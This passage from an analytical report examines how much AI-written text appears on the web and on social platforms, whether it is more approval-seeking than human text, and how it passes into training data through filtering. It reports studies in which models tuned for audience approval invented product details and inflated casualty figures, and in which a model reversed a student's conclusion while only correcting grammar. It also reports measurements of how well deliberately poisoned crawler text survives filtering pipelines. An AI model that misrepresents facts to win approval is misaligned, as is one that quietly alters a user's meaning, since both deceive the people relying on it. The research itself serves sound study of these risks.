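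Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2024) made the largest academic comparison of platforms in *Are We in the AI-Generated Text World Already?* They trained a detector on the output of 12 language models and ran it on 2.4 million posts. On Medium, a blogging site, the AI-written share rose from 1.8% in January 2022 to 37% in October 2024. On Quora, a question-and-answer site, it peaked at 39% in August 2023 and then fell to about 20%. On Reddit it was only 2.5% in July 2024, slightly above the 1.7% of human-written Reddit posts that the detector wrongly flagged.

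La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli (2025), in *Machines in the Crowd?*, also found little AI text on Reddit. They checked nine million longer comments from 51 large communities and counted only those that their detector rated at least 99% likely to be AI-written. Outside r/teenagers, the share peaked at 6.3%, on the science forum r/askscience in July 2023. It reached 8.5% on r/teenagers, but the detector had been flagging comments there since before ChatGPT, and the researchers think cruder software wrote them. Lowering the threshold to 95% doubles the estimated prevalence.

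More recently, the company Pangram analysed about a million posts seen between April and June 2026 by users of its browser extension who gave permission. The table combines Pangram's results, as The Decoder reports them, with the latest figures from Sun and colleagues. Pangram's columns count only posts written entirely by AI.

| Platform | Sun and colleagues, 2024 | Pangram, 2026, 50–250 words | Pangram, 2026, over 250 words |
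|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | not measured | 30% | 41% |
| Medium | 37% | 28% | 31% |
| X | not measured | 9% | 29% |
| Quora | 20% | not measured | not measured |
| Substack | not measured | 12% | 10% |
| Reddit | 2% | 3% | 13% |

Pangram has the same commercial interest here as in its Amazon study. Spero told 404 Media that the real shares are probably higher, because people who install an AI detector are likely to avoid AI text. That is plausible, but these people may also follow unusual accounts, with effects that are hard to guess. The results for Medium are at least close to those of an independent team that used a different detector. Fortune (2026) reported that LinkedIn blocks hundreds of thousands of automated comment attempts a day and has given users a way to flag "AI slop".

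Whether readers like AI-written posts depends on the platform. On Medium, Sun and colleagues found that AI-written articles received an average of 69 likes, compared with 128 for human-written ones. The gap persisted among authors with similar numbers of followers, so the greater use of AI by authors with few followers does not fully explain it. Among authors with up to 1,000 followers, AI-written articles averaged 49 likes and human-written ones 79.

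La Cava and colleagues compared the scores (upvotes minus downvotes) of AI-written and human comments on Reddit in 102 combinations of community and month. They found no reliable difference in 76, while AI comments scored higher in 25 and lower in one. Ten of the 25 come from a relationship advice forum, where the average effect means that an AI comment would outscore a human one in about 64% of random pairs, ignoring ties. This overstates the advantage, because the researchers calculated the effect only from resamples in which the difference was significant. AI comments were also longer, and the comparison didn't adjust for length. Another seven of the 25 come from r/teenagers, some of them from months before ChatGPT existed.

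The available figures for LinkedIn come from a company that sells AI detection. PPC Land, a marketing news site, reports that AI-written posts about leadership and inspiration averaged 2,635 likes and comments, compared with 1,504 for human posts. In both technology and finance, AI-written posts led by only about 7%. A few viral posts can greatly change averages like these. Still, in these studies AI text does best where readers come for advice or encouragement, which is also where an approval-seeking style would be most useful.

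Readers' beliefs about who wrote a review can affect their ratings more than the text does. Knight and colleagues showed people product reviews that were correctly or falsely labeled as written by a human or an AI. Participants gave lower ratings to reviews labeled as AI-written, whether a human or an AI had written them, but they rated AI-written reviews labeled as human as highly as real human reviews. AI posts may therefore lose approval on sites where readers have learned to spot them.

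### What crawlers collect

Common Crawl collects SEO pages, since He and Govindan drew their main sample from its archive. The crawl's make-up also favours them, because most of its pages come from small sites with few links. These sites make up 99% of all domains in the study by Visokay and colleagues. The median one has only 9 to 28 pages in a sample, so a crawl may hold a small fraction of a site with 26,000 posts about eggs. Owners of SEO sites want search engines to find them, so they have little reason to require a login or block crawlers.

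Reviews are harder to collect. Common Crawl saves a page as the server sends it, without running the page's scripts, which is why He and Govindan found little text on pages that need scripts to display their content. Many shops load customer reviews this way, so a crawl could easily contain the moisturiser's sales text but none of its reviews. Large review sites can also restrict crawlers, but their text is for sale elsewhere. Lerman and colleagues got their Trustpilot reviews from a commercial data provider. None of these studies measured how many reviews Common Crawl holds.

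Social networks restrict access most tightly. LinkedIn and X show little to visitors who haven't logged in. LinkedIn uses robots.txt to exclude unapproved crawlers, and Reddit has done the same since 2024. Medium articles and Quora answers are closer to ordinary web pages, so a crawler can collect them unless the site blocks it or the text is behind a paywall. The platforms with the most AI-written posts may therefore not contribute the most to a crawl.

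A closed platform can still supply training data by other routes. Reddit signed agreements in 2024 that give Google and OpenAI access to its posts. Meta trains its models on public posts from Facebook and Instagram, and xAI uses posts from X. Bulk copies also circulate, such as the Pushshift archive that La Cava and colleagues used, which covers Reddit up to the end of 2024. A developer with one of these sources may train on far more social text than it would get from Common Crawl, although Reddit, the most widely licensed of these platforms, also has the least AI-written text in the table.

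For a developer who relies on public crawls, pages from commercial sites are the most likely of the three kinds to reach training data. Reviews arrive in smaller, unknown amounts, and the crawls don't include most social posts. This affects which habits a model could pick up, because such a crawl contains many AI-written attempts to attract searchers or sell products but few AI-written replies that tell a particular person they are right.

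## Is AI-written web text more approval-seeking than human text?

AI-written web pages score about twice as high for positive tone as other pages, but part of that gap probably comes from the kinds of pages people use AI to write. When researchers compare texts of the same kind, the difference is smaller, and sometimes the human text is more positive. Very few studies have measured approval-seeking itself.

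### The positivity test

The main evidence comes from the sample of newly archived pages that Dolezal and colleagues used to estimate AI's share of the web. They also tested six common beliefs about how AI text affects online writing, including the belief that online writing feels increasingly "sanitized and artificially cheerful". In their survey of 303 US adults, 72% leaned towards agreeing with that belief.

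To test this belief, the researchers ran a sentiment classifier on the first 500 characters (about 80 words) of each page. The classifier, trained on tweets, estimates how likely a text is to be negative, neutral or positive and assigns the most likely label. AI-written pages had an average positive score of 0.70, compared with 0.34 for other pages. Across 33 monthly samples, the correlation between the share of positive pages and the amount of AI text was 0.56, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

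Dolezal and colleagues interpret the rise in positive tone as a symptom of the "sycophantic and overoptimistic nature" of language models, but they did not measure sycophancy.

The correlation is weaker evidence than it looks. AI's share of new pages rose from almost nothing to 35% between 2022 and 2025, so anything else that rose over those years would correlate with it. If the Internet Archive had started saving more online shops in those years, positive tone would have risen alongside AI text even if AI had no effect on tone. The usual remedy is to remove the trend, for example by checking whether months with an unusually large jump in AI text also had an unusually large jump in positive tone. The researchers used a plain correlation instead. They report a probability of 0.0003 that chance alone would produce a correlation this strong, but they calculated it as if the months were independent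 of each other, which is wrong when the data follow a trend.

A correlation also doesn't show how much the tone changed. If AI pages score 0.70, other pages score 0.34 and AI's share grows from zero to 35%, the overall average should rise by 0.35 × 0.36, or about 0.13. A rise of that size would suggest that AI had added cheerful pages to an otherwise unchanged web, while a much smaller one would suggest that many AI pages had replaced equally cheerful human pages.

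### Cheerful pages or cheerful writers?

The gap between 0.70 and 0.34 doesn't depend on trends, but it comes from comparing different kinds of page, and Dolezal and colleagues did not adjust for type of site. Visokay and colleagues found AI text much more often on .com sites than on .edu or .gov sites, and a shop's page is usually more cheerful than a court's, whether a person or an AI wrote it.

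A financial motive alone seems unable to explain a gap of 0.36. He and Govindan found signs of such a motive on about 80% of AI-dominated sites and 60% of other sites. If AI pages scored higher only because more of them are commercial, the gap would be only 0.20 even if every commercial page scored 1 and every other page scored 0. With more realistic averages of 0.6 and 0.3, it would be 0.06. This calculation is rough, and the samples differ.

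Finer differences between pages could explain more of the gap between AI and human text. A local newspaper and a skincare shop both earn money from visitors, but only the newspaper reports bad news such as burglaries. To separate the effect of the writer from the effect of the subject, researchers need to compare AI and human texts written for the same purpose.

Comparing sentiment would not measure approval-seeking, even if the AI and human texts were perfectly matched. "The bridge reopened early and residents are delighted" is positive without seeking the reader's approval. "That sounds awful, and none of it was your fault" reassures the reader, but a sentiment classifier may well label it negative because of "awful" and "fault".

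### Petitions before and after an AI tool

Petitions are a useful case because people write them to win signatures. In 2023 Change.org, the largest petition site, added a tool that drafts a petition from a short description of a cause. Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues (2026) collected 1.5 million petitions from before and after the change for *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes*. They compared the tone of 237,020 English-language petitions from before the tool with 182,229 from 2024. Positive tone rose modestly, neutral tone fell, and the typical level of negative tone did not change.

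This comparison holds the type of text fixed, but it has no control group, so other changes between 2022 and 2024 could have affected the result. The later period also includes both AI-written and human petitions. In mid-December 2023, the team's own classifier labeled 68% of petitions in countries with the tool as AI-written. If the share was similar in 2024 and the tone of human petitions hadn't changed, AI-written petitions would differ from human ones by about one and a half times the modest overall shift.

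The study has stronger evidence on other features of style. The United States, Britain and Canada got full access to the tool 11 weeks before Australia, so the researchers could compare trends in the two groups. Access to the tool made the median petition 54 words longer, an increase of about half, and raised its reading level by one and a half school grades. Petitions also became more similar to each other. Plain verbs such as "stop" had dominated titles before, but "implement" and "establish" became much more common, a change that makes titles sound more official than flattering.

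Independent raters judged petitions published after the tool's launch to be better written and more persuasive, but the share that received a comment within 30 days did not rise. The estimated effect was −2.5 percentage points (95% confidence interval −6.4 to +1.3). Corpus and colleagues suggest that readers may have suspected AI, or that people promote a petition less when they haven't written it themselves.

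### Replies in the same Reddit threads

In *AI-human hybrid conversations*, Chakraborty, You and Banerjee (2026) asked GPT-5.2 to continue 120 Reddit threads about entertainment, gaming, technology and relationships. They compared the tone of its comments with that of the original human ones, which predate ChatGPT. To measure tone, they used VADER, a tool that adds up scores for individual words and converts the total to a number between −1 (negative) and +1 (positive). Human comments averaged 0.14 and the model's averaged 0.29.

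When the researchers gave the model a persona based on real users, including samples of their comments, its average score fell to 0.22. The persona comments were about as long as human ones (36 words against 34), while the model's default comments averaged 79 words. VADER adds up word scores before scaling the total, so a long, mildly positive comment can score higher than a short one. Length may therefore explain some of the original gap, but the personas also changed the model's style, and the study can't separate the two effects.

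Another part of the gap may arise because the model's comments are less hostile. On a toxicity scale from 0 to 1, human comments averaged 0.108 and the model's default comments 0.028. A comment without insults scores as more positive even if it contains no extra praise. Chakraborty and colleagues also found a more positive tone on Moltbook, a site where AI agents write all the posts, than in their persona simulation, but the Moltbook discussions cover different subjects.

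Replies on one site in one style of conversation may not represent AI text in general. AI-written product reviews tend to give more stars, but *The Impact of LLM-Generated Reviews on Recommender Systems* (2026) found generated text only slightly more positive than human text. *Linguistic Characteristics of AI-Generated Text* (2025), a survey of 44 articles, reports that AI text was consistently more neutral than human text in the studies that checked, but results for positive or negative tone were inconsistent. AI-written news contained less fear and anger than human-written news, while AI-written hotel reviews were more emotional than human ones. More than half of the surveyed articles tested only GPT-3.5, so these results may not apply to newer models.

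### Essays that models revised

Many people write a draft and then ask a model to improve it. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, studied this with 86 student essays from 2021 about self-driving cars. Each student had revised their essay after expert feedback. The researchers gave the original drafts and the same feedback to models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, then compared the models' revisions with the students' own.

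The students' revisions changed the meaning of their essays slightly and in various directions, while the models' revisions changed it more, and mostly towards support for self-driving cars. One student had concluded that the benefits did not outweigh the drawbacks, so America wasn't ready. A Claude model, asked only to correct the grammar, wrote that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits.

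That edit is the opposite of sycophancy towards the user, because a sycophantic model would have kept the user's conclusion. It may still make the text acceptable to more readers, but the study did not test this with readers. The revisions also increased positive emotional words by 37% to 54% and negative ones by 24% to 38%, while the students usually changed either by less than 5%.

*CLEAR* (2025), another study of rewriting, found no general move towards positive tone in arguments that a Llama 3.1 model had rewritten. Nearly half became clearly more negative relative to their original score and just over a quarter became clearly more positive, while the average score barely changed.

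Abdulhai and colleagues found a different sign of approval-seeking in a second experiment, in which 100 people wrote about whether money leads to happiness. The share of essays that took neither side was 69% higher among people who relied heavily on a model than among people without access to one. Avoiding disagreement is part of an approval-seeking style, but a sentiment score doesn't measure it. The researchers assigned access at random, but participants chose how heavily to use the model, and those with no strong opinion may have been the most willing to let it write the essay.

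The team also compared reviews of about 9,000 papers submitted to ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, selecting papers that each had one human review and one that a detector attributed to AI. The AI reviews gave an average score of 4.43 and the human ones 4.13. The study's abstract describes the difference as a full point, which these averages do not support. Each pair of reviews covers the same paper, so differences in quality between papers can't explain the gap. However, reviewers who have a model write their reviews may be more lenient anyway, and a difference of 0.3 points is small.

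### Agreement without cheerfulness

Even angry text can agree with its readers. In *How Large Language Models play humans in online conversations*, Cirulli, Cimini and Palermo (2025) asked GPT-4 to write comments for two Reddit forums from the 2016 US presidential election, one supporting Donald Trump and one supporting Hillary Clinton. The prompt included earlier comments by the user GPT-4 was meant to imitate. In the Trump forum, 22% of these comment histories opposed Trump, and in the Clinton forum, 11% opposed Clinton. Yet GPT-4 wrote almost no comments against either forum's candidate.

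The researchers also gave GPT-4 invented histories. More than half of its comments supported the forum's candidate when the history did, but fewer than 30% were hostile when the history was hostile. When GPT-4 imitated real users or invented supporters, its comments were more often negative in tone in the Trump forum than in the Clinton forum, even though it avoided dissent in both. A comment attacking Clinton in a Trump forum would count as negative even though it told readers what they already believed.

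However, GPT-4 may not have been much more agreeable than the people it replaced. The real comments it had to recreate were mostly neutral about the candidates, so a user's history overstates how often they would have dissented in a particular thread. GPT-4 also classified the comments, and may have misclassified some written in its own style.

*I understand your perspective* (2026) comes closer to measuring approval-seeking. It compares model replies with human replies from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change it. All the human replies had changed the poster's mind. GPT-3.5 was about twice as likely as the human writers to answer an expression of support with support, and 50% more likely to answer an appeal to similarity with another. But Llama 2 and Mistral, two other models from 2023, generally echoed the poster less than the human writers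 did. Approval-seeking therefore varied between models, and a result for one of them is weak evidence about AI text as a whole.

### Training a model to win an audience

Some publishers may go further than using an ordinary assistant and train a model on whatever attracts customers or followers. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, simulated this for sales, elections and social media. A model wrote two versions of each sales pitch, campaign statement or post, based on real product descriptions, candidates' biographies or news articles. Twenty simulated readers with different personas, all played by GPT-4o mini, then explained their opinions and chose the version they preferred.

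El and Zou trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, in two ways. The first method trained the model to reproduce the version that most readers chose. The second, called text feedback, also trained it to predict the readers' comments, which could teach it why a version had won. El and Zou then tested the models on new products, candidates and articles, and used GPT-4o to look for harmful text.

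The table shows the results of text feedback. A gain of 5 points means the trained model won 55% of contests against its untrained version.

| Task and model | Gain (points) | Harmful text before and after training |
|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 0.5 | Misrepresentation: 0.9% to 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 5.9 | Misrepresentation: 2.3% to 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 3.0 | Populism: 26.7% to 29.9%; disinformation: 5.7% to 7.2% |
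| Elections, Llama | 4.9 | Populism: 23.0% to 25.0%; disinformation: 5.1% to 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 7.5 | Disinformation: 1.7% to 4.8%; encouraging unsafe behaviour: 1.6% to 1.9% |
| Social media, Llama | 2.4 | Disinformation: 7.8% to 5.5%; encouraging unsafe behaviour: 1.0% to 1.4% |

Harm increased in nine of the ten measurements, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. One trained model advertised a watch case as silicone when the product description didn't mention the material. Another raised the death toll of a bombing from at least 78 to 80. A campaign statement that had praised the candidate as a defender of the Constitution became an attack on the "radical progressive left".

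Most of the increases are small in absolute terms. The 14% rise in deceptive marketing in El and Zou's abstract is Llama's increase from 2.3% to 2.6%. If the check covered all 1,024 test products, misleading pitches rose from about 23 to 27, which could easily be chance. The abstract also pairs this rise with a sales gain that came from the other training method. The clearest increase is in Qwen's social media disinformation, which nearly tripled, but the same training reduced Llama's.

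El and Zou also tested whether real people had the same preferences as the simulated readers. People compared pairs of product descriptions by Llama and chose the trained model's version in 520 of 925 cases, or 56.2%. The simulated readers had chosen it in 55.9%. The test covered only one model and one task, so it doesn't show that real voters or social media users would respond the same way.

The experiment shows that optimising for engagement does not necessarily produce agreeable text. An attack on political opponents can win over an audience that dislikes them, and an invented product feature can sell a watch case without flattery. El and Zou did not measure praise, cheerfulness or agreement, so these may also have increased. A sentiment classifier would probably label the attack as negative, even though it helped win the reader's approval.

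### What AI text replaces

The second claim in the chain is that AI-written engagement content is more approval-seeking than the human text it replaces. The moisturiser shop would have needed a product description anyway, so the fair comparison is with human-written descriptions of similar creams. None of these studies made that comparison for ordinary web pages.

Nobody would have paid people to write most of the articles on a site with 26,000 of them about eggs, so they displace very little human writing and mostly add to the crawl. If they are more cheerful than the average page, they make the crawl more cheerful, even if a human would have written them in the same tone. The mix of page types therefore weakens the case that AI has a more cheerful style, but supports the looser claim that AI makes the crawl more cheerful overall.

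AI text is probably raising the share of positive writing in crawls, by an unknown amount, but the evidence doesn't establish that it is more approval-seeking than human text. The measurement closest to approval-seeking covers three models from 2023 on a single forum, and only one of them produced more ingratiating writing than people did.

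## How much of this text survives into training data?

Most published filters check a page's form and topic, not who wrote it, so fluent AI prose passes them. Strict quality classifiers, which discard about nine in ten pages of any kind, are the most likely to remove an AI-written review or sales page. Nobody has measured how much AI-written engagement content reaches a training set.

Leading laboratories publish little about their filters, so what is known comes from open pipelines. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) write in *The FineWeb Datasets* that developers often treat their data selection methods as trade secrets, and that the makers of Llama 3 and Mixtral released their models' weights but not the pretraining data.

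### A review page in FineWeb

FineWeb is an open dataset of 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Penedo and colleagues at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets, built it from 96 Common Crawl snapshots. Suppose a blogger publishes a model-written 700-word article comparing five oat creams, with affiliate links, and Common Crawl collects the page.

The pipeline drops URLs that appear on a blocklist of adult sites, then extracts the main text from each page's HTML, leaving out most menus and boilerplate. The article is the main text, so it should come through whole. A language classifier then keeps pages it rates at least 65% likely to be English, and fluent English prose passes this filter easily.

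The next step removes near-duplicates within each snapshot. The program breaks each page into overlapping five-word sequences and compares compressed fingerprints of them. If two pages have a similarity of s, measured by the sequences they share, the chance that the program treats them as duplicates is 1 − (1 − s⁸)¹⁴. That is 77% for a similarity of 0.75 and 5% for 0.5. If 300 shops paste in the same manufacturer's description of a cream, most of the copies disappear, but if each shop asks a model to reword it, the versions may differ enough for all 300 to stay. This step can therefore favour AI text over copied human text.

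Rule-based filters then look for signs of a badly formed page. Some rules come from older datasets and remove pages that are too short, repeat themselves or contain placeholder text. Penedo and colleagues added three of their own, which remove a page if:

- at most 12% of its lines end in punctuation,
- at least 10% of its characters are in duplicated lines, or
- at least 67% of its lines are shorter than 30 characters.

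An article in full sentences and paragraphs passes all three rules. A bare list of ingredients and sizes would fail, and the moisturiser shop's original three-sentence description is probably too short. The rules therefore favour longer engagement content, such as buying guides and advice articles.

The blogger's article is now in FineWeb, but many developers filter further. For a stricter version called FineWeb-Edu, Penedo and colleagues had Llama 3 rate 460,000 pages from 0 to 5 for educational value, focusing on school-level knowledge. They trained a small classifier to imitate the ratings and kept only pages scoring 3 or more, which removed 92% of the dataset. The classifier favours topics such as education and history over business, entertainment and travel. A comparison of five creams would probably fail, whether a person or a model wrote it. An AI-written article on how skin retains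 moisture might pass, even if the blogger published it only to sell cream.

Pages with user comments matter too, because they contain replies to particular people. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) measured how many such pages survived the filters of Dolma 3, another open dataset. The rule-based filters kept 28.8% of the pages, the English filters kept 40.4% of those, and the quality classifier kept 47.1% of the remainder, leaving 5.5% overall.

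### Do quality filters favour AI prose?

In 2020, text that looked machine-written was usually bad. *Generative Models are Unsupervised Predictors of Page Quality* (2020) used detectors of GPT-2 text to find low-quality web pages, and the detectors worked better than classifiers trained to find spam. The pages they found included machine translations, essay mills and pages stuffed with search keywords. Models now write fluently, so a filter for incoherent text no longer removes their output.

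Some filters may even select for this text. The best-known case is the classifier in *DataComp-LM* (2024), usually called DCLM, a project that compares ways of selecting training data. The classifier learned from about 400,000 documents, half of them examples of good text and half random web pages. The good examples came from highly rated posts on r/ExplainLikeImFive, a Reddit forum for simple explanations, and from OpenHermes 2.5, a collection of instructions and answers. *Gaperon* (2025), a report on a family of English-French models, describes the OpenHermes instructions as synthetically generated. DCLM's definition of good text therefore comes partly from model-written text.

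The choice worked well on benchmarks. When the researchers kept the top-scoring 10% of pages, models trained on them scored 41.0 on DCLM's main set of tasks, compared with 35.7 when the good examples came from Wikipedia. Other developers have since reused the classifier. *GneissWeb* (2025), for example, adds a second one trained partly on synthetic data. DCLM's own web text all dates from before 2023, so its benchmark results are almost no evidence of how the classifier scores pages written with ChatGPT.

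Zhang, Jiang and colleagues come closest to a direct test in *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026), a study of tools that feed junk text to AI crawlers. One tool, Poison Fountain, generates readable text with deliberate errors, mostly in the style of technical documentation. DCLM's classifier scored 42.6% of this text above its threshold, compared with 11.2% of real English pages from a raw crawl. Part of that gap may come from the documentation style, which would probably raise the score of human text too.

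The researchers also rebuilt three full pipelines and measured how much text survived each. Only 28.1% of their raw crawl sample was in English, so the second row of the table is the first divided by 0.281, an estimate of the survival rate for English pages.

| Text | FineWeb | C4 | DCLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw crawl, all languages | 8.7% | 15.3% | 0.2% |
| Raw crawl, English pages (estimated) | 31% | 54% | 0.7% |
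| Poison Fountain text | 13.0% | 50.8% | 0.1% |
| Real technical documentation | 0.3% | 55.3% | 0.2% |

Poison Fountain text survives no full pipeline at a higher rate than ordinary English pages, despite its high scores from DCLM's classifier. The DCLM column has too little data to support a comparison, since 0.1% of the Poison Fountain text is a single document. No filter removed the text for being wrong, and most of the losses came from one rule that requires most words to contain a letter. That rule removes an even larger share of real documentation.

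Another of the team's experiments shows how much form matters. They filled web pages with nonsense from a simple word-chaining program, and 91.9% of the pages survived the FineWeb pipeline. When they removed the punctuation at the end of each paragraph, only 16.4% survived. An AI-written review has this punctuation and also makes sense.

A filter based on perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is to a language model, could favour AI prose more directly. Such filters keep predictable text, and AI text tends to be predictable. Poison Fountain text had a median perplexity of 31, compared with 42 for pages in FineWeb. DCLM tested a perplexity filter and found it only slightly worse than its classifier.

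Tripto, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *One Model Is Not a Crowd*, generated comments on YouTube videos with 35 language models and compared them with human comments from 2018 and 2019. They bundled the comments into longer documents and applied standard pretraining filters. The filters kept the most text from the human comments and from comments by several models that were each given a different angle. Comments from a single model without an assigned angle were more alike, and fewer survived.

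The filters' quality classifier put most of the unguided AI documents in its middle tier and spread the human ones more widely. A developer who drops only the bottom tier might therefore keep a larger share of the AI text than of the human text, but keeping only the top tier might have the opposite effect. The comparison somewhat favored the human text, because the researchers had chosen top-ranked human comments and removed spam and abuse.

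None of these tests used ordinary AI-written reviews or sales pages. DCLM's classifier probably scores an AI-written explanation higher than a typical web page, since it was trained on similar text, but it may not do the same for an AI-written advertisement. If so, the filter would change the mix of engagement content as well as the amount, removing sales pitches and keeping friendly advice, which is closer to an assistant's usual style.

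A model can influence training data without writing any of it. According to Hugging Face's blog post about the FineWeb dataset, Meta used Llama 2 to help build the quality classifiers for Llama 3. If a model rates its own style highly, a filter based on its ratings favors that style too. *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (2026) studied a similar bias by automatically rephrasing web documents, and describes its figures as approximate.

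### Comparing earlier and later crawls

Hugging Face also checked whether newer crawls contained more AI text and whether they produced worse models. To estimate the amount of AI text, the team counted seven words and phrases that ChatGPT often uses, including "delve", "rich tapestry" and "certainly!". Their frequency stayed roughly constant until the crawl from the 14th week of 2023, about four months after ChatGPT's release, and then rose steeply.

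To compare the quality of the 96 crawls, Hugging Face trained two models on each. Every model had 1.8 billion parameters and was trained on 27 billion tokens, after basic filtering and the removal of duplicates. Some crawls produced much worse models than others, and the company could not find out why. The latest crawls, which had the most ChatGPT phrases, produced good models. Hugging Face concludes that AI text did not seem to do drastic harm and might even have helped, but that this may not hold for much larger training runs.

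This is weak evidence about later crawls. At the growth rate Visokay and colleagues measured, about 5% to 7% of pages contained AI text in early 2024, when FineWeb's crawls end, compared with 24% in August 2026. The benchmarks tested knowledge and reasoning, mostly with multiple-choice questions, so a model could have become much more flattering without its scores falling.

### From crawl share to training share

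A type of page can make up a much larger or smaller share of the training data than of the crawl, because each selection step changes the proportions. Suppose AI-written engagement pages make up 10% of a crawl, and the filters keep 10% of all other pages. If the filters keep 2% of the engagement pages, those pages make up 0.002 / (0.002 + 0.09), or about 2%, of the filtered text. If they keep 20%, the share is 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.09), or about 18%. These figures assume pages of equal length, but AI text is more common on longer pages, which contribute more tokens.

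How much of this text survives depends mostly on filtering. *CRAW4LLM* (Yu, Liu and Xiong, 2025) reports that developers often discard over 90% of what crawlers collect. DCLM kept 3.8 trillion of 240 trillion tokens, or 1.6%. Filters also differ in what they keep, which is why *Nemotron-CC* (Su, Kong and colleagues, 2025) used several classifiers to build its dataset. It compared the 1,000 web domains that supplied the most high-quality pages according to FineWeb-Edu's classifier with the top 1,000 according to DCLM's, and found only 368 domains on both lists.

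Selection begins before filtering, because Common Crawl covers only a small part of the web, according to its main crawl engineer in *Common Crawl's Impact on Generative AI* (Baack, 2024). The crawler prioritises well-linked sites, but this does little to favour pages that pass quality filters. *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data* (Ostendorff, 2026) compared 5.7 million sites and found almost no relationship between how fully Common Crawl had covered a site and how many of its pages passed a strict quality filter (a correlation of −0.08).

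Developers could remove many small commercial sites by keeping only well-linked pages, and AI text is most common on poorly linked sites. But in DCLM, keeping the top 20% of pages by link rank produced worse models than applying no extra filter (26.1 against 27.5 on the main tasks). A developer focused on benchmarks therefore has little reason to filter this way.

Ostendorff also found that about half of the variation in quality scores lies between sites and half within them, so pages on one site tend to pass or fail together. If a filter gives high scores to the style of the site with 26,000 articles about eggs, thousands of them could enter the training set. Crawlers may soon add to this effect by using classifier scores to choose pages. Yu and colleagues propose using DCLM's classifier to decide which pages to crawl next, and Ostendorff proposes sampling about three pages from each site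 and then crawling the high-scoring sites in depth.

Developers usually combine many years of crawls, which lowers the share of AI text because most of it is recent. If AI text was negligible before 2023 and then grew as Visokay and colleagues estimate, it would make up only about 3% of a pool of crawls from 2013 to August 2026, with each year weighted equally. FineWeb also removes duplicates only within each snapshot, so a page that stays online can enter the dataset many times, and a page from 2015 has had more chances to do so than one from 2025.

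Penedo and colleagues found that repetition across crawl snapshots helps. When they removed duplicates across all snapshots, starting with the newest, they lost up to 90% of the text in the oldest snapshots. What remained of a 2013 crawl contained more advertisements and keyword lists than the text they had removed. Pages that keep reappearing seem to be better on average than pages that vanish, so repetition probably reduces the weight of short-lived spam sites.

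Finally, developers mix web text with other sources. One recipe that DCLM tested, based on the first Llama model, takes 67% from Common Crawl and the rest from Wikipedia, books, code, research papers and question-and-answer sites. In that mix, text that makes up 18% of the filtered web data makes up 12% of the training data. The proportions can also change during training. For the final stages of its largest model, the DCLM team used 30% mathematics and 70% web text, with an even stricter threshold that kept only the pages most like the classifier's examples of good text.

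### Synthetic text that developers add on purpose

Many developers also use models to generate training text. Models wrote 1.9 trillion (30%) of the 6.3 trillion tokens in Nemotron-CC, largely by rephrasing web pages. Su and colleagues, who built the dataset, added this text because strict filtering removes about 90% of the data and leaves too little for long training runs such as Llama 3.1's, which used 15 trillion tokens. When they released the dataset in December 2024, only about a tenth of pages in the newest crawls contained AI text, and older crawls had less, so the dataset almost certainly contains far more AI text that its developers generated than AI text that was already on the web.

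Not every developer reports how much of its training data is synthetic. Microsoft trained its Phi-3 models on 3.3 and 4.8 trillion tokens of filtered web pages and synthetic text, according to a passage quoted by Hugging Face, but the passage doesn't give separate figures for each. Some model output in training sets isn't AI-written in the usual sense. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes using a model to transcribe PDF documents, then filtering out pages on which the model got stuck repeating itself.

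Developers have more control over the tone of synthetic text they generate for training than over pages like the blogger's article. They choose the model, the instructions and the source material, and can ask for a neutral tone or discard a bad batch. A shop owner who picks "Persuasive" from a menu wants the text to win readers over, and the developer who later trains on the page doesn't know about that choice. But if models can pick up a manner from other models' text, rephrased pages could pass on approval-seeking too, and in larger amounts. A developer who finds that a new model flatters users would need to rule out its own synthetic data before blaming the web.

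### Keeping AI text out

The most direct remedy is to run a detector over the crawl and discard what it flags. Open Pangram is estimated to catch 72% to 93% of AI text and wrongly flag 4.5% of human text. If a detector with those rates filtered 1,000 English pages, 330 of them AI-written, it would remove between 238 and 307 of the AI pages and about 30 of the 670 human ones, reducing the AI share from 33% to between 3% and 13%.

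False alarms cluster on certain sites and on pages that mix languages, so the human-written pages lost would not be a random sample. Commercial detectors raise fewer false alarms, but running one on billions of pages could be expensive. Even Open Pangram has 3 billion parameters, far more than the small classifiers that pipelines normally use. A perfect detector would still remove AI-written software manuals and keep gushing sales copy written by humans.

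Using only text from before 2022 or 2023 avoids nearly all AI writing without a detector. All 240 trillion tokens in DCLM are that old, but only 3.8 trillion remained after strict filtering. A training run of 15 trillion tokens would therefore have to use each page about four times or use weaker filters. The model would also learn nothing from the web about later events. A developer could limit that loss by adding recent text only from selected sources, such as news sites and official documents.

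Watermarks would help identify AI text if most of it had them. A text generator can add one by slightly favouring certain words in a pattern that a program can recognise. The pattern survives copying but weakens when someone edits or translates the text. A label stored in a file's metadata is less useful, because it disappears when someone pastes the text into a website, and a training pipeline keeps only the words.

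Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires providers of text generators to mark their output in a machine-readable way, except for tools that only assist with standard editing or don't substantially change the user's text. The Act set a start date of August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed giving generators already on the market until February 2027. Both dates are too late for the AI text published since 2022, which will stay unmarked in the archives. Marks help only developers who can read them, so companies would have to share their detection tools or agree on a standard.

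In *SynthSentry*, Myakala, Namburi and colleagues (2026) propose testing a whole collection of text instead of single pages. Their tool measures the variety of its vocabulary, how quickly rare phrases drop off, and how much three small language models' predictability scores for each document differ. AI text tends to have less variety, fewer rare phrases and closer scores. The tool then calculates how far the collection is from text written before AI writing became common, allowing for normal variation and for overlap between the three measurements. For example, if vocabulary variety in older collections averages 0.60 with a standard deviation of 0.02, a collection at 0.54 is three standard deviations away on that measurement.

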